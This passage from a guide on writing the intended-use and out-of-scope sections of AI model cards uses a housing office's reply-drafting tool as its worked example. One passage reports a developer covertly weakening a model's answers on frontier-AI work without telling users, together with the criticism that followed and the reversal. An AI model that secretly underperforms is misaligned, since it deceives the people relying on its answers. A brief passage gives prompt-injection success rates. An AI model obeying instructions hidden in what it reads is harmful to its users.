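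The human check needs the most detail, because people tend to assume it works. Hospitals have tried a similar check on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such replies. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts, nearly always had to edit them before sending, and did not consistently save time.

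Officers who have seen a run of good drafts may also stop looking closely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Comparing a date with a repairs log is easier than reading a mammogram, so the officers should do better. Still, a reader would learn very little from "a human reviews the output" about how many errors get through.

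In *For the record*, a review of speech tools for clinical notes, human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech recognition, but omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what isn't there. This is why the housing officers go back to the tenant's questions. The review also reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. If a housing reply took as long, each officer would spend nearly two hours a day on the check, and the office should know this before it promises the check.

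Under *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), the office would also describe how staff do the work now and explain why a solution without AI isn't enough. If officers already answer most emails in a minute by pasting in standard paragraphs, the office may have no case for the tool.

### From one use to the whole model

The housing office could complete this write-up in a few days. Suppose the developer of the underlying model wanted to write up every use, and distinguished 20 tasks, 10 user groups, 8 settings and 5 modes of access, such as a chat app, a programming interface and a downloadable copy of the model. That makes 20 × 10 × 8 × 5 = 8,000 combinations, which would take one person about 36 years at one working day each. Adding the languages and levels of human checking counted earlier would raise the number of combinations to 120,000.

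Many of the combinations are absurd or very rare. If the developer could discard nine in ten of the 8,000, four people could write up the remaining 800 in about a year, which a large company can afford. But as in the mapping step, the developer still wouldn't know the facts about each setting, and if it guessed them, it would be assessing an imaginary setting.

The number of scenarios to test grows quickly even when the uses come from real informants. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports a project by NIST and Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers interviewed 17 experts from the US financial sector. Their worksheet separated direct users, such as a loan officer, from indirect ones, such as the loan applicant. The interviews yielded six uses, including writing credit memos and supporting call-centre staff. The researchers used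 a language model to help expand these into 107 more detailed scenarios, about 18 per use, and two researchers checked every scenario. At that rate, 800 uses would become more than 14,000 scenarios, each needing tests. The rate partly reflects how far the researchers chose to go, but they also judge that an exhaustive list of uses would be "exceedingly difficult" to obtain and keep current. Their six uses were all internal to the institutions, and none dealt directly with customers.

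Language models can reduce the work of writing up a use, but they can't supply facts that nobody has collected. Tirupathi and colleagues' generator takes a description of a use and searches published sources for evidence that a risk applies. They gave it a generic description of a model that forecasts house prices, based on the property company Zillow. Zillow had closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions, but the generator found research on accurate forecasting and rejected the risk of poor performance.

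### Grouping uses into classes

A developer can instead write up classes of use, as the Berkeley profile suggests. Merging the 20 tasks into 5, the 10 user groups into 3, the 8 settings into 3 and the 5 modes of access into 2 leaves 90 write-ups. Some uses are easy to group across industries. Choong and colleagues interviewed experts who named call-centre support and help for programmers, which are much the same in a bank and a retailer. The experts also named reports of suspicious transactions, which are more specific to finance.

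The EU AI Act also groups uses into classes. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that each use on the Act's high-risk list combines a purpose, an AI capability, a deployer and the people subject to the system. Legislators assessed these uses in the abstract, so companies still have to assess the risks of their own systems. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an AI agent's regulatory status depends on its field of application, not its architecture. A developer therefore can't determine that status without knowing where the agent will be used.

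Grouping use cases into classes hides the differences between them, and one of those differences may be what makes a use dangerous. "Drafting letters for public bodies" would include both the careful housing office and a neighbouring city that sends every draft automatically. If the developer rates the class by its worst member, the housing office gets a warning that doesn't fit and may learn to ignore warnings. Rating the class by a typical member would wrongly reassure the neighbouring city. The developer could split each class into three by level of human checking, but then it would have 270 write-ups.

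### Leaving the write-up to deployers

The developer can also leave the work to deployers. Like the charity, the housing office knows its own setting but would still need the developer to tell it where the model tends to fail.

Fifty housing offices might also choose fifty sets of fields, and then nobody could compare their write-ups. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns of fragmentation across deployers with no common oversight, testing or transparency, and regards it as the failure that the Act's rules on risk management and human oversight should prevent. A shared template would help, and *AI Cards* (2024) proposes one with a machine-readable version, which could let a regulator search hundreds of write-ups at once. But several of the financial experts told Choong and colleagues that smaller institutions may depend more on vendors for AI products and support, so these institutions would probably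 rely on the vendor's description too.

Some uses would go unrecorded. For example, if a housing officer pastes a tenant's email into a public chatbot from a personal account, the office doesn't know about it and the officer won't write it up.

The developer and the deployer can divide the work, each covering some of what the other lacks. The developer might define a class as "drafting replies to the public from records that the deployer supplies, where a trained staff member checks each reply before sending it", and publish the model's known faults for that class. The housing office would then check its own write-up against that definition. If it later switched on automatic sending to clear a backlog, its use would fall outside the class, and anyone with both documents could see that the developer's evidence no longer applied.

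## Writing the intended-use section of a model card

The housing office wants its model's developer to tell it whether the model is suitable for drafting replies to the public from the office's own records, with a trained officer checking each reply. The answer belongs in the intended-use section of the model card. A developer can fill that section by naming tasks, capabilities, users and settings, or the products that contain the model, or by referring to a usage policy. Most of the documents below combine two or more of these approaches, but the office can't find its answer in any of them.

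### Five ways to state a purpose

A task is a piece of work that someone can hand over and later check. On its Transparency Hub, a set of public summaries of its models, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as strongest at "well-scoped everyday tasks", fixing bugs, and creating polished documents, slides and spreadsheets. A reader can turn "fixing bugs" into a test by collecting a hundred bugs that programmers have already fixed and counting how many the model fixes. But the reader can't infer from the list how often the model will succeed, or whether it is unsuitable for a task that isn't listed. Sonnet 5.5 can surely write a letter, for example, though the description doesn't mention letters. A writer can prevent this confusion by stating whether the list is complete and which tasks the developer has tested.

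Task lists can also be too broad to test. NVIDIA, which offers Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 on its own site, reports that the intended uses on the model's card cover a broad range, beginning with content creation. Content creation could mean a birthday poem or a leaflet on drug doses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* includes uses that are easier to test, "complex infographics" and "historically accurate scenes". A historian, for example, could check a picture of a Roman street for mistakes.

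A capability is a general ability that many tasks draw on. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the model is particularly suited to applications that require agentic performance (working in many steps, often with tools), advanced coding, algorithmic development, very long inputs, or an understanding of images, audio and video. The housing office can infer where Google thinks the model is strong. But a reply about a blocked drain needs none of these capabilities, and the office can't tell from them whether the model will copy the plumber's appointment correctly.

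Developers probably favour capabilities because they already have scores for them. The Gemini 3 Pro card's evaluation section also covers agentic tool use, long inputs and multimodal abilities. Mitchell and colleagues instead started with what their smile detector was for and used that to decide what to test. Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro in many languages, but the intended-usage entry doesn't mention languages. A council with many Polish-speaking tenants can't tell whether Google left languages out on purpose.

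A capability list is more informative when the model serves a narrow field. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as specialising in the reasoning that robots need, such as understanding space and time and detecting whether an action succeeded. A warehouse manager could tell from this description that the model might be relevant, but would still have to ask which robots it is meant for.

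Some developers describe only how hard the work is. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 uses the phrase "complex, real-world work". In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch post for two newer models, Astra is for "your hardest projects" and Sol for "everyday work". This helps a buyer choose between the two, but it is little help in judging whether either suits a particular job, since a job can be routine for a person and difficult for a model. An officer can explain a rent account with three backdated corrections in a minute, while a model may add them up wrongly. Price and speed are even less informative, because they are reasons to buy a model for a purpose the buyer already has. OpenAI introduced the three GPT-5.6 models as a flagship, a lower-cost option and the fastest of the family, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes its model as "efficiency-focused".

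A developer should name users and settings specifically enough that a reader learns who can operate the model safely and where. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) names "users, developers, and enterprises", which excludes almost no one. Its use cases include "enterprise workflows", which could mean approving loans at a bank or sending invoices from a bakery. On the card's own benchmark for automating such workflows, the model scored 30.4%, well above its predecessor's 17.0% and GPT-5.6 Terra's 23.6%. The card's description of the model as "well-suited" is therefore fair as a comparison with other models, but a firm that read it as permission to leave a workflow unattended would be making a serious mistake.

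Naming the intended users is more informative when the developer controls who gets access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, but organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, has a section on "trust-based access" and reports test results under headings such as medicinal chemistry and genomics. A reader can infer that the developer checks who the users are and has tested the model in their field, but not how carefully those users check the model's answers.

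The fourth way is to list the products that contain the model. The Gemini 3 Pro card does this under "Distribution", where the entries include the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and an application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their own products. A reader learns something from the app and the search mode, because Google runs both and the public uses them, but much less from the API, because other companies could use it to build any kind of product. If a supplier built the housing office's tool through the API, the office would learn from this list only that Google permits such products under its terms.

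Finally, a developer can point to its usage policy. In the Transparency Hub's summaries of Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the "Acceptable Uses" row contains the same words, "See our Usage Policy". A reader can infer that anything the policy doesn't forbid is allowed. For a general-purpose model this may be the most accurate of the five statements, and the developer never has to update a list of uses. But permission to use a model for a job doesn't show that the model does the job well. Anthropic describes Haiku as a fast, small model and Opus as its leading one, but because the row is identical for both, it can't help the office choose between them. A tester also can't design a test for "everything we don't forbid". Anthropic's short description of each model's strengths, a few rows higher, is much more useful for both purposes.

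### How current documents compare

The table shows what the housing office would find if it looked up seven recent models. Two entries come from launch posts, where Anthropic and OpenAI describe most plainly what their newest models are for.

| Document | Purpose as stated | Way of stating it | What the office still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro card, November 2025 | Agentic work, advanced coding, algorithms, long or multimodal inputs | Capabilities, with products listed separately | Whether short, ordinary letters are an intended use |
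| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash card, August 2026 | Agentic and enterprise workflows, video reasoning, coding | Broad tasks, settings and users | Which workflows, and who should check the results |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 5.5 summary, October 2026 | Well-defined everyday tasks, bug fixes, documents, slides, spreadsheets | Tasks, with a link to the policy | Whether a reply to a tenant counts as one of the documents |
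| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5.2 launch post, November 2026 | "the most daunting technical challenges" | Difficulty and users | Whether it would write routine letters better than a cheaper model |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 launch post, November 2026 | Astra for the hardest projects, Sol for everyday work | Difficulty | How often "everyday work" goes wrong |
| NVIDIA, page for the open-weight Gemma 4 | A broad range, including content creation | Broad tasks | Which safeguards the office must add if it runs the model itself |
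| Google DeepMind, Gemini Robotics ER 2 card, July 2026 | Reasoning for robots | Capabilities in one field | Nothing it needs, because it can rule the model out |

The office can make a decision only from the last row, and that decision is to look elsewhere. This is because the robotics card's purpose is narrow enough to exclude most readers, not because the card is unusually detailed.

NVIDIA's page for Gemma 4 gives far more precise limits, though they concern inputs. The largest version accepts videos of up to 60 seconds at one frame per second. A setting controls how much detail the model takes from each image, and the page recommends low values for captions and high ones for small print. An office that received photographs of handwritten letters would know which values to try first. Developers can evidently state measurable conditions when they want to. They have a particular reason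 to do so for open-weight models, because they can't monitor people who run the models on their own machines.

Earlier cards named more specific users. OpenAI's card for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, listed AI researchers and practitioners as the primary intended users, and included writing assistance and entertainment among the secondary uses. According to the card for BLOOM, an open model released in 2022 by a large international group of researchers, the model was created for public research on language models. The card separated direct uses, such as generating text, from downstream tasks, such as answering questions and summarising. Researchers were a plausible main audience for both models. By 2025, developers were selling general-purpose models to the public and to businesses of every kind, so a card that named researchers as the main users would have been wrong. Google wrote "users,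 developers, and enterprises", though it could have listed several more specific groups.

The pace of releases makes careful writing harder. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists 28 cards for the Gemini family alone. Sixteen are dated 2026, including the Gemini 4 Argon card, which Google updated in October. A team maintaining that many cards will reuse text. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, it said it hoped that more information about intended uses would help developers build responsibly. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* repeated the list of capabilities almost word for word and referred readers to the older card for limitations and acceptable usage. Readers can't tell whether anyone reconsidered the list, though the two models may well have had the same strengths.

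Developers also change these entries after release. An earlier copy of the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card listed agentic workflows, coding tasks and enterprise workflows as use cases. Google later added "complex video reasoning". The card has no list of changes, so a deployer who read the first version cannot tell that the intended use has grown, or whether new tests prompted the addition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) handles this better because it begins with a dated change log. When the company corrected its scores on a set of health tests, for example, it logged the date and the reason. A developer could easily keep the same kind of log for the intended-use entry.

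### Statements about models and about systems

A model-level statement covers the trained model, regardless of what anyone builds around it, while a system-level statement covers one product. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without wheels and steering. An engine maker can publish the horsepower, but only the maker of the whole car can say whether it will tow a caravan.

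Anthropic's tests illustrate how much the product around a model matters. The company measured how well its models acknowledge other points of view when they discuss politics. Through the API with no added instructions, Sonnet 5.5 scored 41.4%, below the 45.7% of its predecessor, Sonnet 5. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, which gives Claude standing instructions to treat different views even-handedly, Sonnet 5.5 scored 60.2% and Sonnet 5 scored 52.9%. Sonnet 5.5 did better on a broader measure of even-handedness in both settings, so it is probably the better choice overall. But a publisher who wanted opposing views in every answer, and who built a product on the API without instructions, would get slightly less of them by upgrading. A model card that simply recommended Sonnet 5.5 "for political discussion" would leave out this difference.

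Two products built on the same model can be meant for different users. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, share an underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions explains that Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. A description of the underlying model would apply equally to both, so Anthropic can distinguish their intended uses only by describing the safeguards and who gets access.

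A system card can include more detail because its author knows facts that a model's developer otherwise has to guess. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) describes a product that can operate a remote web browser, run code in a terminal with limited network access, and connect to services such as Google Drive. A company considering the product could use this description to work out which of its files the agent might reach. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that ChatGPT searches the web by default but many products built through the API don't, so OpenAI measured factual errors both with and without browsing. Without web access, the more careful of GPT-5's two main models gave wrong answers to 40% of one set of short factual questions. This error rate is more relevant to someone building an encyclopedia app through the API than to the average ChatGPT user.

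Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that every system card state the intended use in its opening section, with the model card as a subsection or a linked document. The system card would also define the operational boundaries, so that an adopter can see when a use might become hazardous. These boundaries resemble the operational design domain of a driverless car. A system card would also suit the housing office, which could copy in the developer's model-level findings and add the repairs log, the officers and the rule that nobody sends an unread draft.

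In practice, a system card often reports mainly on the model. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI ran its tests on disallowed content without system-level safeguards to check the model's own behaviour. It did the same for attempts to trick the model into giving harmful help, but it left the protections on when it tested answers to users under 18. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader has to notice which applies before relying on a score. The card is thorough about safety, with long sections on honesty and on monitoring the model's reasoning, but none of its first ten sections is devoted to intended use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) opens in the same order, with safety, training data and internal deployment.

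A statement about a system's intended use can be as uninformative as one about a model's. Twenty-six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and are "built to handle everything". That phrase excludes no uses, even though the company knew which tools the agents had and what limits it had placed on them.

Even through an API, customers seldom get the model alone. xAI adds a fixed instruction about its safety policy to Grok 4 Fast and filters what users send. A customer who downloads an open-weight model gets neither protection unless they build it themselves. Anthropic ran most of its security tests on Haiku 5.5 without the protections in its own products. Attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded within 15 attempts in 0.2% of coding cases, but in 24.4% of cases where the model operated a computer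 through its screen. Anthropic describes Haiku as built for "browser use", among other things. A company making its own browsing assistant should treat the second figure as a reason to add protections, while a customer of Anthropic's products can't tell how far the built-in protections reduce it. The intended-use entry would be safer if it named the protections that browsing requires.

### Rewriting a vague statement

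Suppose the developer of the housing office's model had published this invented entry:

> Our most intelligent model yet, ideal for complex writing and enterprise workflows, for individuals and organisations of every size.

Nothing in it is necessarily false, but the office can't use it. The developer could replace it with the following, in which the test results are also invented:

> Version 2.1 drafts replies to letters and emails in English, using records that the deployer supplies with each request. We tested it on replies of up to 300 words about bills, repairs and appointments. Of 1,000 drafts, 30 contained a wrong date or sum. We ran the test through our API with the instructions published below, no web access and no extra filters. We assume that someone who knows the records checks each draft before sending it. We publish separate results for coding and translation. The model can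 do many other tasks, but deployers should run their own tests before using it for them.

| Old wording | New wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Our most intelligent model yet" | "Version 2.1" | The ranking expires with the next release. The version number identifies what the developer tested. |
| "complex writing" | "drafts replies to letters and emails in English, using records that the deployer supplies" | People disagree about what is complex. A tester can collect letters and records and repeat the test. |
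| "enterprise workflows" | "bills, repairs and appointments", up to 300 words | The office can compare these subjects and lengths with its own post. |
| "ideal" | "Of 1,000 drafts, 30 contained a wrong date or sum" | The office needs an error rate to decide how much checking to pay for. |
| "individuals and organisations of every size" | "someone who knows the records checks each draft" | The size of the organisation matters less than whether the user can spot a mistake. |
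| No mention of the set-up | API, published instructions, no web access, no extra filters | The result belongs to one set-up. A deployer can see what it has changed. |
| No mention of untested uses | "For anything else, deployers should run their own tests first" | The model stays general-purpose, but the letter test doesn't lend support to other uses. |

Stating the error rate is probably the change that a marketing department would resist most and that would help the office most. If the office's emails resemble the test letters, about 180 of its 6,000 drafts a month would have a wrong date or sum, leaving each of the twelve officers 15 to catch. The office could run a trial with a few known errors planted in the drafts and count how many the officers find.

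A general-purpose model would need dozens of paragraphs like this one. The 90 classes of use in the earlier calculation, at about 110 words each, would take roughly 10,000 words. That is too long for a model card, but short compared with the safety documents that developers already publish. The card could include the five or six classes that the developer advertises most and link to the rest. If the developer has no test results for a use that it advertises, it should either run the test or state in the entry that it hasn't.

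## Writing the out-of-scope list

Some of the housing office's tenants write in Polish. Suppose the model's card rules out languages other than English and gives no reason. The office can't tell whether the developer never tested Polish, or tested it and found a wrong date in every fifth draft. In the first case, the office could ask a Polish speaker to check 100 drafts, and might find that the model does well. In the second, it should look for another model.

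### Five reasons to exclude a use

A developer may exclude a use because nobody has tested it, the model did badly in a test, the use is illegal or harmful, it would hurt the developer's business, or a filter already blocks it. The reason determines what a deployer can do next.

| Reason | What the deployer can do | What would lift the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | Test the use on its own cases | Good results |
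| Tested and found wanting | Choose another model, or add a check that catches the fault | A better version that passes the same test |
| Illegal or harmful | Drop the use, however accurate the model is | A change in the law or in the developer's view of the harm |
| Commercially barred | Ask for permission | An agreement with the developer |
| Technically blocked | Apply for access, or use another model | A change to the filter |

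OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, gives unusually clear reasons for its exclusions. It puts every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not, because the model's performance varied with the set of labels it had to choose from, so each application needed its own test. Even for image search in a closed setting, OpenAI advised thorough testing with a fixed set of labels first. A museum that wanted to sort its photographs could tell from this that it would need to settle its labels and then check the results on its own collection. The card also limits the model to English, since OpenAI had not deliberately trained or evaluated it in any other language.

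A blanket exclusion suited a model for researchers, but a company that sells a model to businesses can't rule out every business use. People may also ignore a warning that covers everything. CLIP's weights are public, and its model card page recently showed about 6.4 million downloads in a month. Many were probably automated or for research, but the count doesn't show how many people put the model into a product.

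OpenAI was stricter about surveillance and facial recognition. It ruled certain uses in these areas always out of scope, "regardless of performance", so a police force's use of CLIP for them would be out of scope even if the model did extremely well in the force's own tests. The stated reason is that such uses could be premature, given the lack of testing norms and checks on fairness. Norms and checks can improve, so this reason supports a temporary exclusion better than a permanent one. If OpenAI objected to surveillance in itself, it should have said so, because better checks would not answer that objection.

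OpenAI's card for GPT-2, quoted on Hugging Face's page for the model, excludes uses because of a known fault. Models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction", so OpenAI did not support uses that require the text to be true. This covers news reports, medical leaflets and replies to tenants without naming them. Today's models are far more accurate, and the same exclusion would rule out much of what people now pay for. A current card could keep the idea, give an error rate, and rule out uses where a mistake does harm and nobody checks the output.

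Commercial exclusions are unrelated to how well the model works. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, although Claude is very good at programming. A reader who mistook this restriction for a warning about quality would waste time testing the model.

Filters enforce some exclusions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch post from June, says that separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It deliberately made the filters broad and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. A reporter who asked "What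 is protein?" got the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A biology teacher whose lesson plan is flagged can see that nothing is wrong with it if they know Anthropic is worried about weapons, and can continue with Opus.

An entry about a filter needs a date as well as a reason, because filters change. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* links to a later announcement of changes that substantially reduced false alarms in biology.

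### Lists that only repeat the usage policy

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 Pro applies Google's general policy on prohibited uses, then names four types of system that developers should not build the model into. These are systems that:

1. do something dangerous or illegal
2. put the security of Google's or anyone else's services at risk
3. involve sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise harmful activity
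4. spread false information, misrepresent something or otherwise mislead people.

Nearly all of this list concerns people who intend harm, so the housing office, which intends none, would find almost nothing in it that affects its plans.

The card does report weaknesses that matter to honest users, but in other places. Under "Known Limitations", Google warns that the model may state falsehoods and sometimes runs slowly or times out. Two pages later, it lists as one of the main risks that the model may perform worse over several turns of conversation. Google did not base any exclusions on these weaknesses. Timeouts are a reason to keep the model off an emergency line, for example, and the risk of worse performance as a conversation continues is a reason to test the model before letting it tutor a pupil for an hour.

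Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the card for an image generator, has the same gap. It lists occasional confusion between left and right as a weakness, but a furniture maker could use the model for assembly diagrams that show screws on the wrong side without violating any policy. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for acceptable usage, and that model produces only text.

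Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also refer readers to the company's usage policy for prohibited uses. On page 11 of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic notes that "output quality varies by language" without naming a language. The multilingual test results come almost 190 pages later. Those results could help a housing office decide whether to use the model in Polish, if the office found them and they covered Polish.

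A developer can reasonably have one usage policy for all its models, since fraud is wrong with any of them. To check whether a model's out-of-scope list adds anything to that policy, a reader can cross out every entry that people can only violate knowingly. If nothing is left, an honest customer can't learn from the list where the model fails.

### Inherited lists

A robot can injure people in ways that a chatbot can't, so a robotics model needs its own exclusions. But for acceptable usage, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) refers readers to the company's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026). That card refers them to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3 Pro card has the list of four types of system given above. Google published that list eight months before the robotics card, and it doesn't mention robots.

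The same applies to the robotics card's known limitations. Gemini 3 Pro's occasional timeouts are a nuisance in a chat window but much more serious if a robot is holding a pan of hot oil when the model stops responding.

The robotics card adds two rules. Users must "use discretion" before putting the model into production, commercial or public settings, a rule too vague for anyone to check. They also must not use it for safety-critical work. Google's examples are healthcare, transportation, and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

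The rule on safety-critical work is much more useful than the inherited text, because a hospital with good intentions can see that it applies. A warehouse manager would find it harder to interpret. A robot that drops a crate of wine damages property, but the manager would still have to decide whether safety protocols are "vital" there. Google also gives no reason for the rule beyond the possible harm. The card reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring human safety, but a hospital can't tell whether the model did badly on tests of hospital work or Google never ran any.

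A newer card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), published in September, starts an even longer chain, with five links. It sends the reader to the card for 3.7 Flash, then to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash and finally 3 Pro. Someone probably copied the entry without reading it closely, because the entry on the 3.8 Flash card still gives directions for "Gemini 3.7 Flash".

On an automated multilingual safety test, Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash. Google's reviewers checked the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. A new exclusion may therefore have been unnecessary, but nothing in the model card suggests that anyone considered one.

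A model card can reasonably inherit some claims from another model's card. Google judged Gemini 3 Flash unlikely to have certain dangerous capabilities because the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's thresholds for them. The same reasoning fails for weaknesses, since a small model may well get things wrong that a large one gets right. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026) takes its known limitations from Gemini 3 Pro. Google recommends Flash-Lite, a cheap, fast model, for tasks such as translation. A travel company considering it for translating hotel reviews needs to know where it does worse than Pro, and the Pro card doesn't include that information.

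An inherited list is easy to spot when it names another model. Copied text is harder to spot, but it usually contains nothing specific to what the new model does. A developer could avoid both problems by printing the full list on every card, with the date someone last reviewed it for that model.

### The limit that Claude Fable 5's users couldn't see

Fable 5's launch post left out a fourth restriction, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Anthropic would limit the model's help with developing frontier (the most advanced) language models, including tasks such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many machines. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The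 possible methods included modifying the user's prompt and steering the model's internal processing.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. AI companies probably send far more than average, so the true share was probably lower, but an engineer at one of them could not have worked it out.

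Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported a fierce reaction. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology.

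Critics also worried about academic testing, according to Understanding AI. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 writes training code might have scored the weakened answers and published the result as the model's real ability. Similarly, a customer with a failing training run might not have known whether a bad suggestion was a mistake or was caused by the restriction.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for the restriction and for keeping it secret. In the system card, it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms already banned building competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. It explained the secrecy in a post that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic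 said that users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

The argument about false alarms has some merit, since the visible filters flagged a question about protein. But a user can respond to a visible filter's false alarm by rephrasing the question or switching models, whereas a hidden filter's false alarm gives the user a worse answer, which they may act on.

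Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction within 48 hours. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. The revised system card's changelog records the change. Anthropic kept the restriction, although Willison wanted it dropped entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether competitive or about safety, to stop others from building frontier models with Fable, but that hiding the limit was a serious mistake.

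If an exclusion has both commercial and safety reasons, the developer should state both. For example, a university that posed no commercial threat could reasonably ask for an exemption from a rule against competitors. Its case would be weaker if Anthropic mainly feared speeding up AI research in general.

Hidden limits are the hardest fault to detect from outside. In this case, Anthropic stated the restriction on page 13 of the system card but left it out of the launch post. Without that page, a researcher might have noticed only that Fable 5 was oddly poor at one type of programming, which could have many innocent explanations. The critics knew what to object to because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, and it would be a pity if other developers concluded that they should disclose less.

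### Drafting the list

No developer can list every use that a general-purpose model is not meant for. Mitchell and colleagues advised developers to name the out-of-scope uses that people might be tempted to try, and this advice still works. A developer can find these uses in its failed tests, customers' questions and its own advertisements.

The invented list below belongs to version 2.1, the model whose rewritten card covers drafting replies to letters and emails in English.

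| Out-of-scope use | Reason | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in languages other than English | Not tested. | Test 200 of your own letters, with a fluent reader checking every draft. |
| Adding up accounts with more than ten entries | Tested. 90 of 500 totals were wrong. | Have ordinary software do the sum and give the model the total. |
| Sending replies that nobody has checked | Tested. 30 of 1,000 drafts contained a wrong date or sum. | Add an automatic check against your records, and test it. |
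| Handling emergencies | Tested. 1 request in 400 took more than a minute. | Nothing in this version. |
| Deciding who gets housing, credit or benefits | Harmful. The model can't reliably give applicants the real reason for a refusal. | Nothing in this version. A higher accuracy score would not be enough. |
| Posing as a real person or public body | Harmful, and often illegal. | Nothing. |
| Training a competing model on the output | Commercial. Our terms forbid it. | A written agreement with us. |
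| Writing programs that break into computers | Blocked since 3 March because of the risk of attacks. The filter refuses and tells the user. | Security teams can apply for access. |

Two sentences should follow the table. The first is "We have not tested any use that isn't listed here or under intended uses." It resembles CLIP's blanket exclusion but doesn't forbid anything, and it keeps readers from assuming that unlisted uses are approved. The second is "We do not weaken or redirect answers except in the ways listed here." A developer that can't truthfully write this has left an entry out of the table.

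The housing office can now act on its Polish emails by collecting 200 of them and finding a fluent reader. The neighbouring city, which sends every draft automatically, learns how often its letters may contain mistakes and what it could do about them. Neither would have learned this from a ban on fraud and hate speech.

The entries about failed tests come near the top because most readers are honest and need them most. They are also the entries a sales team will want to cut. Lawyers may prefer to replace the whole table with "not for any use where errors could cause harm". That wording might protect the developer in court, depending on the law, but the office couldn't tell from it whether a wrong appointment date counts as harm.

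The developer should review the list for each new version. It can rerun the 500 sums on version 2.2, and if only two totals are wrong, it can relax the entry and log the date and the result. It should also rerun the tests that version 2.1 passed, since a new version can do worse than the last, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did on the multilingual safety test.

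## Meeting disclosure laws and giving an exclusion legal effect

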